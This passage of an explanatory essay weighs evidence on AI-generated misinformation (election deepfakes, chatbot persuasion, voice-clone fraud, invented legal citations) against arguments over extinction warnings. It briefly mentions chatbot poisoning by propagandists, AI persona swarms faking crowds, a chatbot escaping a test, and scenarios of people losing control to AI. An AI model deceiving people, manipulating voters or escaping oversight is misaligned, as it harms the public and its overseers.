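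In that example, only the 42 percent figure was measured. In the autumn of 2020, the political scientists Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger ran two survey experiments with 5,724 Americans. In one, they placed an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren in a news feed made to look like Facebook's. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* (2024) reports that a deepfake video deceived 42 percent of viewers, compared with 44 percent for audio and 42 percent for plain text. These rates are high, but the video was no more deceptive than audio or text. The experiment measured belief among people who had no choice about seeing the fake, and fakes have improved greatly since 2020.

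### The elections of 2024

Almost two billion people could vote in 2024, the first big election year after ChatGPT's release. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections. Narayanan, who had also co-written the 2023 reply to the extinction statement, was sceptical of warnings about both extinction and AI misinformation.

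*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. In one of these, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI clone of it to speak to voters. The paper estimated that a fake similar to any of the 39 deceptive ones would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, using an actor or a photo editor. It also cited a News Literacy Project count of misinformation about the American election, in which "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut video, appeared seven times as often as AI-generated material.

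This review covers what people made, or at least what journalists noticed, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the database may have many gaps. Their cost estimates also compare making a single fake by hand with making one using AI. At $300 each, a thousand versions made by hand would cost $300,000, while a model could produce them for very little. They reply that a thousand versions would compete for the same viewers, so producing them cheaply would add little influence.

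The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, tried to count fakes that had spread widely, which is closer to measuring what people saw. Carter reports in *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results* that the institute's researchers confirmed 16 viral cases during the British general election and 11 during the European elections. They found more in the United States, but still in volumes they called "relatively moderate", according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*. The institute told Parliament it had found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated falsehoods meaningfully affected any result that year. It explained that there was little such material compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and that the people who consumed it often already agreed with it.

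One reason the election was quiet may be that people had taken the warnings seriously. After a robocall in a clone of President Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters to stay at home, the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls and fined the man responsible $6 million. Sixteen states passed laws on AI in campaigns, and OpenAI stopped its users from generating images of real people. Experts quoted in *Not the AI election* (Tuquero, 2024) gave such measures some of the credit. If they were right, the quiet election does not show that the warnings were mistaken.

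Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* argues that too little data exists for confident conclusions on either side. This objection is strongest for effects on votes. An experiment would need about 157,000 people in each of two groups, one shown the fakes and one not, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a half-point shift in a candidate's support. Nobody has run such an experiment. Yet a shift that small could decide a close race such as Georgia in 2020, which Biden won by about a quarter of a point.

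### From Ireland to the American midterms

*From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) describes the threats that the Turing researchers followed in 2025, when more than 100 national elections were due. These included financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout, and the "poisoning" of chatbots, in which propagandists fill the web with false articles in the hope that models will repeat them. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots and found that they repeated claims from a pro-Russian network of sites a third of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues later used different questions and found a rate of 5 percent. They attributed most of the failures to a shortage of reliable pages on the subjects in question.

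Days before Ireland's presidential election that October, a fake video imitating the national broadcaster's news programme showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. It circulated on Facebook for hours before Meta removed it. The video did not change the outcome, and Connolly won with 63 percent of the vote.

In the United States, the most obvious change by 2026 was the amount of money behind AI-generated campaign advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that academics find these advertisements by following press reports, searching for AI disclaimers and having trained coders look for signs of AI. They had identified 33 by May, with about $20 million behind them, and 164 by early September, with almost $80 million. By the last weekend before the 3 November vote, the totals were close to 300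 advertisements and more than $187 million. The spending was over 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

The academics say their count is too low, because no federal rule requires a disclaimer and 69 percent of the advertisements they had found by September carried none. But the $187 million does not measure deception, because it includes an advertisement that nobody was likely to mistake for a recording, in which Democratic politicians in bronze armour plot inside a Trojan horse. A more realistic advertisement showed the Democratic candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11", and another showed James Talarico, also a Democrat, scribbling in a Bible with a crayon.

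More than 90 percent of the spending supported Republicans, but the Democrats won by a landslide. El-Sayed and Talarico both won. In KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), the Democratic strategist Basil Smikle suggested the advertisements may have failed to sway voters partly because they were often absurd. They may also have damaged the candidates who paid for them. Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* describes a 2024 New York University experiment in which viewers trusted a fictional candidate less when an advertisement disclosed its use of AI. However, up to 37 percent of viewers didn't remember seeing the disclosure.

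The election result alone can't show that the advertisements failed, since El-Sayed might have won by more without them. But there was little reason to expect a large effect. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns, and their best estimate of the persuasive effect of campaign contact and advertising in general elections was zero.

Foreign campaigns had even more trouble finding an audience. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that three groups of China-linked accounts on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles. A Russian operation called Doppelgänger published more than 150,000 posts on X, aimed at American, Israeli and French elections at the same time. CBS News' *Top intel Democrats say they've "war-gamed" how to react* reports that, before the vote, leading Democrats on the congressional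 intelligence committees said that Russia, Iran and China were trying to influence voters but that they had seen no plans to tamper with voting itself. Some operations may not have been discovered yet.

Chatbots' accidental errors also reached few voters. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 8 percent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the midterms. In a separate audit, about 92 to 95 percent of chatbots' answers about who could vote, and when, where and how to do so, were mostly right, though accuracy was lower in Spanish. A wrong date could keep someone from voting, but no study has counted how many people missed the election that way.

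### Why more falsehood may not mean more believers

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier predicted much of this in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), an article in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*. They responded to fears that generative AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and more personalized.

On quantity, they argued that the internet already held far more falsehood than anyone could read, and that most people still saw very little of it. Demand limits consumption, and it comes mostly from a small group of people who distrust established news and look for alternatives. Nir Grinberg and colleagues had found in 2019 that 1 percent of the American voters they studied on Twitter accounted for 80 percent of exposure to fake news sources. A tenfold increase in the supply of misinformation would mostly give that 1 percent more to choose from.

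They made a similar argument about quality. Anyone who wanted a convincing fake photograph could already make one, and most propagandists did not bother because a real photograph with a false caption worked well enough. To personalize messages, a propagandist would still need data about the recipients and a way to reach them, and the evidence that tailoring helps was weak. The 2025 experiments on political persuasion supported that last point, since tailoring added less than half a point.

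Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) provided some of the best evidence on foreign propaganda by matching survey answers from nearly 1,500 Americans to the posts in their Twitter feeds in 2016. They found that 1 percent of users accounted for 70 percent of exposure to accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency, and they detected no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. The study is one of the few to compare the propaganda people saw with how they voted, but it covers only Twitter and posts written by people, not AI.

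Simon and Altay updated the argument after 2024 in *Don't Panic Yet*. They concluded that people have overestimated AI's influence on election results, and summarised this view in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) also plays down deepfakes, but offers a different explanation. Drawing on interviews with political consultants, influencers and fact-checkers, it concluded that the people making the content often left the use of AI obvious, or used it to flatter their own side, because deception carried legal risks and could damage their reputations. If those risks are what hold them back, weaker laws or anonymous accounts could bring more deception even if demand stays the same.

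### Persuasion and fake crowds

The sceptics' argument depends on falsehoods having to compete for attention. This is less true of chatbots, because people come to them with questions. Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments in which about one in ten Canadian and Polish participants, and about one in 25 Americans, changed their voting intention after talking to a chatbot told to persuade them. The participants had signed up for paid studies and reported only how they intended to vote. But a company that runs a popular chatbot could easily reach people if it wanted to favour a candidate, and the users might not notice.

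Another way around the problem of distribution is to create a fake audience. AI personas can reply to each other, join local groups, and in time make a fringe opinion seem common. Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warned in *Science* in January 2026 that "swarms" of such personas could coordinate with little human help. Gomez of Cohere described the same danger in 2023, when he said people come to believe what they hear from all sides.

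Investigators have found primitive networks of fake accounts that use AI. An article from the University at Buffalo describes 171 fake accounts that used ChatGPT to promote one party in Ghana's 2024 election and smear the opposition leader. The number of accounts does not measure their influence, however. The networks exposed before the midterms mostly failed to attract real people, but a successful network would be harder to find, so the known cases may make the technique look weaker than it is.

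### Falling trust and the liar's dividend

Even a fake that no one believes can do damage by making people doubt what is real. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) showed about 2,000 British people a deepfake of Barack Obama. It left more of them uncertain than deceived, and those who were uncertain trusted news on social media less.

The evidence from actual elections is weaker. In *Synthetic Campaign Communication and Election Confidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Christoffersen (2026) analysed two surveys of about 1,000 Americans each, from during and after the 2024 campaign. People who thought they had seen more AI-generated campaign material had less confidence in the election results. However, the surveys measured only how much of this material people believed they had seen. People who already think the system is rigged may be more likely to suspect that material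 is AI-generated, in which case distrust would be causing the suspicion.

Warnings could themselves cause some of the distrust. *Don't Panic Yet* cites a survey of eight countries in which 84 percent of people worried about AI being used to create fake content, many times more than could have seen a political deepfake. Simon and Altay argue that exaggerated talk of AI's effect on elections may lower people's trust in democracy. KPBS reported that after the midterms, 61 percent of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the vote, including 66 percent of Republicans, whose party had benefited from most of the spending.

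People with something to hide can exploit these doubts. In 2019 the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend" and argued that once everyone knows recordings can be faked, a guilty person can dismiss a real one. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a genuine photograph of a crowd waiting for Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was AI-generated. A year earlier, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers suggested that recordings of Elon Musk's claims about self-driving might be deepfakes. The judge called the argument "deeply troubling" and ordered Musk to answer questions under oath.

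Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from calling reports of real scandals misinformation. Their five survey experiments, published in the *American Political Science Review*, involved more than 15,000 Americans. Participants saw a report as text or video, followed by one of several replies from the politician. Politicians who called a text report misinformation won back some support, and did better than those who apologised or kept silent. The tactic worked on supporters of both parties, but it had little effect when people had watched a video.

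The result for video was reassuring, but the researchers ran the experiments before anyone could produce realistic video from a typed sentence. Viewers may now be more willing to believe that a damaging clip is fake. The experiments also measured support for a politician straight after a denial, whereas in most real scandals journalists would confirm the report. And politicians dismissed true stories as lies long before AI. To show that AI has increased the liar's dividend, someone would have to repeat the experiments and find that denials of video now work.

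### Money lost to impostors

Fraud is easier to measure than persuasion because it ends in a bank transfer. In the best-known case, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call in early 2024 on which the finance director and other colleagues were all deepfakes. The employee sent the criminals about $25 million.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center first reported AI-related complaints separately in its figures for 2025, published in spring 2026. It received more than 22,000 such complaints, with losses of about $893 million, mostly from investment scams. Those losses were around 4 percent of the nearly $21 billion that Americans reported losing to all internet crime.

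These figures come from forms that victims fill in online. Someone who never realised that a caller's voice was cloned would not mention AI, and someone who wrongly suspected a clone might, though the first mistake is probably much more common. Many victims report nothing, out of embarrassment or because they expect no help. The Federal Trade Commission has tried to correct for this underreporting among older Americans, who reported losing $2.4 billion to fraud of all kinds in 2024. It estimated that they actually lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, depending on how many victims it assumed had not reported.

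The FBI total may also include thefts that would have happened without AI. Suppose a cloned voice raises a fraudster's success rate from one call in 100 to two. The clone then accounts for half of what he steals, but a count of AI-related fraud includes all of it. So $893 million is probably less than the total lost to fraud involving AI, but it could be more or less than the losses AI caused. Still, it represents thousands of people who believed a deception and paid, and no study of elections offers comparable evidence.

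### Patients and lawyers who trusted the answer

The evidence on false medical answers comes mostly from single cases. In August 2025 doctors in Washington state described a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet and replaced his table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. Three months later he arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had bromide poisoning and stayed in the hospital for three weeks. The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked an older version a similar question, its suggestions included bromide, without a specific health warning.

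A case report can prove that such harm happens but not how often. Doctors see only patients who fall ill, and few doctors ask where a patient got an idea. People whom a chatbot correctly sent to hospital do not appear in such reports.

An Oxford-led trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 compared people using AI models with people using whatever they normally would. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults written descriptions of medical problems and asked what was wrong and what they should do about it. The models alone could identify a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than the comparison group. Some participants had left out important details, and others received a mixture of good and bad advice. The trial found no benefit to the public from the 2024 models it tested, but it could not measure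 injuries because the patients were imaginary.

Courts keep a better record, because judges write down what went wrong. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The researcher Damien Charlotin has since collected rulings from around the world in which a court found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on material made up by AI. His list passed 1,000 cases in 2026, many of them involving people without a lawyer. These cases also document each step from the invention to the harm, since somebody believed the invented material enough to file it. The list omits inventions that judges and opponents missed, and nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. The usual harm was a fine, a lost argument or wasted time.

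### Who gains from alarm about misinformation

Warnings about disinformation have faced a hype charge much like the one made against extinction warnings. In *Bad News*, a 2021 essay in *Harper's Magazine*, the journalist Joseph Bernstein argued that alarm about disinformation flatters the technology companies it seems to attack. Facebook and Google earn most of their money by telling advertisers that they can change what people do. A critic who claims that a few false posts on Facebook can turn citizens against democracy endorses that sales pitch, despite poor evidence that online advertising works so well. Vinsel called this pattern criti-hype. Bernstein thought the companies could accept the criticism comfortably, because it presented them as powerful and then asked them to fix the problem.

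His argument, like the one about extinction, depends on showing that the alarm brought in money, which is difficult. The alarm also led more than 1,000 companies to stop advertising on Facebook in July 2020, in a protest over hate speech and misinformation. The company's revenue that quarter was still 22 percent higher than a year before, so the boycott did it little harm, but that doesn't show that the criticism helped. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, which would be odd if it profited from people believing that falsehoods on its platforms were dangerous and that it was dealing with them.

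Other businesses gain more directly from the alarm. Companies such as Reality Defender and Pindrop sell software to detect deepfakes, and consultants advise banks on fraud. In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte forecast that generative AI would help push American fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027, a figure that has been widely repeated. The forecast starts from $12.3 billion in 2023, which is close to the FBI's total for all internet crime that year, so it does not isolate the losses caused by AI. Forecasts from companies that sell fraud services warrant more caution than the FBI's complaint figures, because the FBI does not sell such services. News organisations also benefit when the public distrusts other sources. *Don't Panic Yet* lists the attention economy, political opportunism and genuine concern among the reasons the alarm persists.

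AI companies have reason to prefer a focus on misinformation to stricter rules, because the usual remedies for misinformation cost them little. In February 2024, 20 technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord in Munich on deceptive AI content in elections, which carried no penalties. That August, OpenAI supported AB 3211, a California bill that would have required watermarks or similar marks on AI-generated content, and opposed SB 1047, the state's bill on catastrophic risks. Neither bill became law.

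OpenAI's choice fits the suspicion better than most of the evidence about extinction warnings does. A labelling requirement would not have delayed any model, and it would have been harder for developers of open-weight models to meet, because their users can remove a watermark. But the choice could also be innocent, since a company can reasonably think that labels are useful and that a particular safety bill is badly written. OpenAI had also been warning about generated falsehoods since GPT-2 in 2019, when it had almost nothing to sell.

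## Whether attention to extinction takes attention from present harms

Extinction warnings could do damage by drawing attention away from present harms, even if nobody profits from them and everyone who issues them is sincere. Lawmakers, reporters and researchers have limited time, and the hours they spend on superintelligence leave fewer for cloned voices or invented medical advice. Testing this claim would require comparing the attention present harms received with the attention they would have received without the warnings. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the warnings, so all the evidence is indirect.

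### The critics' case

*Nature* published its editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, in June 2023, four weeks after the extinction statement. The editorial compared doomsday talk to "a magician's sleight of hand" and argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine encouraged countries to race each other and investors to fund the race, while weakening the case for regulation. It also complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominated the discussion of risk and shut out people with other knowledge.

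Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's work on AI ethics, had made a related argument that March. The pause letter cited *Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models that she wrote with Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. In a reply quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, some of which, including watermarks, they had proposed first. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the recommendations and directed the discussion towards imaginary digital minds.

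Gebru's argument is about blame as well as time. DAIR, the research institute she founded, attributes the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" in a summary of its reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. People who imagine a machine escaping its makers may overlook the responsibility of those who put it on sale.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (not the Margaret Mitchell who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*), told *El País* in April 2024 that concentrating on extinction "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". She also called an AI takeover very unlikely and speculative. Her complaint partly depends on that judgement, because few people would call concern about a takeover a distraction if one were likely.

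BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) describes how talk of human annihilation might distract people from present harms. Hallucinations, misinformation and threats to privacy look trivial by comparison, so people may stop caring about them.

### The argument in premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rewrote the critics' case as a formal argument. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Their verdict therefore needs some discount, though anyone can check the reasoning. The argument runs as follows:

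- Premise: discussion of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, lets companies frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate their bills on possible future AI.
- Premise: if it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.
- Conclusion: it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.

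The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so Swoboda and colleagues question the premises. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they know of no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have both attracted the investors and frightened the public. They add that new money need not lead to neglect of present harms, because some of it could pay for work on them. That is possible, but investors mostly pay for products, and critics would reasonably ask how much of the $25.2 billion went to anything else.

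Executives were influential in policy debates long before anyone worried about superintelligence. In the tobacco and energy industries, they usually played down risks. The philosophers cite Google's chief executive as evidence that AI companies also talk about present harms. In February 2024, he called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from Gemini "unacceptable" while the company took the feature offline. This example is weak, because a company has to respond when its product embarrasses it, even if it would rather discuss something else.

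Their evidence about politicians is better. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. In September 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk. He objected that it could burden the state's AI companies and that it overlooked smaller, specialised models, which might be just as dangerous.

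Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claim that attention to extinction distracts from present harms is largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction may occur. For example, a researcher worried about bias may want to clean the training data, while one worried about extinction may think this achieves nothing. They mostly show that critics haven't proved the link, not that no link exists. For trends over time, they rely on a 2023 blog post by Erich Grunewald, who found that online searches about AI ethics had held steady or grown and that organisations in the field were still raising money.

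Coverage of present harms can grow even if attention to extinction displaces some of it. Suppose newspapers published 100 articles a year on the dangers of AI, 80 of them about present harms, and after the 2023 letters they published 300, with 180 about present harms. The share would have fallen from 80 to 60 percent while the number more than doubled. If the letters created the interest behind the extra articles, they increased coverage of present harms. If ChatGPT would have created the same interest anyway, and newspapers would otherwise have published 240 articles on present harms, the letters reduced that coverage by 60 articles.

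### What happened to people's worries

An experiment can supply the missing comparison, at least for opinions. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

They divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines with opening paragraphs about catastrophic risks from AI, another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact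 would be.

As intended, the headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction claim is correct, they should also have lowered ratings of immediate harms. The table shows the changes Hoes and Gilardi estimated.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
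| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only one of the six numbers is negative, a fall of 0.42. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many at the usual 5 percent level can be expected to produce three or four false positives. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). Of the increases in the table, only February's remained significant.

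The fall still matters because it is what the critics predicted. The June experiment measured impact again and found no effect. Its 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published p-value, runs from roughly −0.18 to +0.40, which excludes a fall as large as May's but not a small one. The results aren't perfectly comparable, because participants in May rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in June rated them all.

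Participants in every group of the June experiment thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to cause them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found a similar pattern when it tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. If the risk of extinction doesn't move most people, it can't be distracting them much from present harms. But a campaigner who leads with it may miss a chance to win support for any regulation.

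*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the Zurich experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". A person can rate every danger ten out of ten, but a parliamentary committee that holds a hearing on one subject has to postpone another. The first two experiments did ask people to rank risks, which forces a choice, but the article mainly reports the ratings. Five headlines in 2024 are also much less exposure than the weeks of alarm in September 2026.

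### News, research and money

In the broadest count of press coverage, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos sorted news from 27 countries by the kind of risk it described. Societal risks got the most coverage, followed by legal and rights-related risks, content safety risks and cognitive risks. Existential risks came fifth of six, ahead only of environmental risks. This ranking is hard to reconcile with the claim that the press is obsessed with extinction, although it doesn't measure which stories ministers read.

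Academic research gives a similar picture. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who are critical of the existential-risk literature, searched two large databases of scholarly work in September 2024 for articles about AI and existential risk. They found 188 after removing duplicates and judged 81 relevant enough to analyse. By comparison, the review of deepfake detection described earlier drew on 56 papers for a single question. The database search misses a lot, since much writing on extinction appears in books and blogs.

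Money is harder to compare because the two fields have no agreed boundaries. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated that Open Philanthropy, probably the largest charitable funder of work on catastrophic AI risk, spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. That November, ten other foundations pledged more than $200 million for AI in the public interest, including protection from present harms. In October 2025, a partly overlapping group pledged another $500 million over five years. Both pledges also cover subjects such as education and the arts, and the $46 million excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety research.

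The two fields also probably do not draw on the same money. Open Philanthropy's other large programmes funded causes such as malaria nets and farm animal welfare, and it might have spent more on those if it had not been worried about extinction. Gebru told The Markup that researchers who uncover harms are "extremely under-resourced", but she was discussing press hype about language models, not extinction.

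Researchers who study misinformation have lost funding for reasons that have little to do with superintelligence. Stanford University wound down most of its Internet Observatory in 2024, after such groups faced lawsuits and a congressional investigation over claims that they helped censor conservatives. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's academic science, cancelled hundreds of grants, including many on misinformation, citing free speech among its reasons.

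### Summits

International summits provide better evidence for the critics. Britain devoted the first one, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to frontier models. Three of its four discussions of risk concerned misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and the fourth covered effects on society, including elections and bias. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a climate summit also neglects air pollution, and that global meetings should deal with global dangers. In defending the agenda this way, they accept that present harms got less time.

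The warning about distraction also reached politicians. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as disinformation and cyber attacks. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* says that governments had shifted their focus away from existential risk by the Paris summit of February 2025, and approves of the change because resources are limited.

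At the Paris summit, economic growth took much of the attention that had gone to extinction. Present harms gained some, as the summit launched a foundation for public-interest AI with an initial $400 million. But France also announced €109 billion of investment in AI, and Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. If the two concerns competed mainly with each other, present harms should have gained more.

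### What legislators passed

Bareis and colleagues report that critics think proposals such as SB 1047 have steered American policy towards speculative threats. They also say Marc Andreessen helped move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking, which is odd, since he has ridiculed the idea for years. Judging by the laws, legislators seem to have found deepfakes easier to act on.

| | Synthetic media | Catastrophic risk |
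|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Take It Down Act (2025) | No general law |
| US states | Some deepfake law in 47 states by mid-2025 | SB 53 in California, RAISE Act in New York |
| European Union | Labelling duties and a ban on generated intimate imagery, both from 2026 | Duties for the most capable general-purpose models, from August 2025 |

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a valid request. The House passed it by 409 to 2. Ballotpedia, which tracks American politics, includes laws on pornography, child abuse images and elections in its count of states with deepfake laws. By the end of 2025, 28 states had laws on deepfakes in political campaigns, most of which require a disclaimer or ban deceptive material near an election.

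The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and to label deepfakes. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that amendments to the act added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December.

Counting all these laws overstates the action taken on misinformation. Much of this legislation addresses abuse rather than false belief, since a generated nude image can ruin someone's life even if everyone knows it is fake. Congress has passed no law on election deepfakes. Telling users that they are talking to a machine does not make its answers correct, and few laws anywhere address hallucinations directly.

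Free speech has been a more visible obstacle to laws against AI misinformation than attention to extinction has. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one because it conflicted with the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what users post, and the other because it violated the First Amendment.

Gebru's institute asked mainly for transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices, and regulation in those areas has made less progress than regulation of deepfakes. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024 and postponed it the following year. The amendments that brought in Europe's ban on intimate imagery also postponed duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, while the duties for the most capable models were already in force.

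Governments gave other reasons for these delays, although the sequence looks like distraction. Colorado's legislators were responding to businesses and a governor worried about costs. The European Commission wanted to lighten the burden on companies and said the technical standards were not ready. Company lobbying against rules in general explains both delays at least as well as fear of superintelligence does.

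In September 2026, senators were discussing a federal law on catastrophic risk in exchange for limits on state laws. That bargain could still produce the effect critics fear. If the final text limited state laws on discrimination or deepfakes, it would trade away some protection against present harms for protection against future ones.

### Remedies that serve both

Attention to either concern may also help with the other. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (TIME, August 2023) that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. In a 2023 interview with The Hub, the physicist Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, gave an example of how the dangers connect. In his example, companies that keep human workers and managers lose to those that replace them with AI, armies and governments face the same pressure, and people gradually lose control without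 any machine rebelling. This route to catastrophe begins with job losses, which critics already count as a present harm.

Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, accepts that money and time are finite but thinks this favours handling present harms and extinction risk together, since separate specialists would duplicate work. Testing, incident reports and outside audits can all address both. An auditor with access to a company's models can check them for racial bias and for whether they help people make bioweapons, and a duty to report incidents could cover both a chatbot that poisons a patient and one that escapes from a test.

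Concern about catastrophe has helped to produce research on misinformation through Britain's AI Security Institute. The government set up the institute's predecessor in 2023 with £100 million, largely out of concern about extreme risks, and the institute's researchers later helped to run the experiments on AI persuasion described earlier. In February 2025, however, ministers changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They kept fraud and child abuse images within its remit.

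### Whose harm counts

Critics answer that using the same audit methods for extinction risks and present harms doesn't guarantee protection from both, because someone still has to decide what the auditor looks for. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares texts by MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR. MIRI wants international control over AI development, including an "off switch". DAIR wants communities to help design technology and to be able to refuse harmful systems even when they are feasible. A global off switch would not give a warehouse worker any say over the software that sets her pace. The comparison uses only one text from each side, so it describes what they want but not how much influence they have.

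*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extends the objection to poorer countries. It quotes one of its authors, who had earlier charged that wealthy parties in the global North are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". Kenya had serious misinformation campaigns before large language models arrived.

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in a way that leaves out some present harms. The risk must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The AI-related fraud reported to the FBI in 2025 came to almost $900 million, but it would fall outside the definition even if the total doubled, because it was spread over thousands of separate complaints. The definition also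 excludes the case of the man who poisoned himself with bromide.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident much more broadly. A single death counts, as does serious harm to one person's health or a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers of the most capable models have to report such incidents under the same part of the act that requires them to assess catastrophic risks.

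## How the two risks compare in size and evidence

Critics who call misinformation more pressing than extinction may mean that it is already happening, is more probable, does more harm on average, causes damage that is harder to reverse, or is a problem where effort achieves more. The ranking depends on which they mean. Misinformation ranks higher on timing and probability, because criminals already use cloned voices to steal money and chatbots will almost certainly invent more court cases next month, while nobody knows whether AI will ever cause human extinction.

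Extinction would be more permanent than the harm misinformation does. A bank may refund a victim of fraud, and voters who believed a fake video can vote differently next time, but nobody would be left to recover from extinction. The comparison is harder for disasters that people survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but lose any real influence over the direction of civilisation, with no realistic way of getting it back. A company that hands its accounts to an AI system does not fit this description, because it can hire accountants again.

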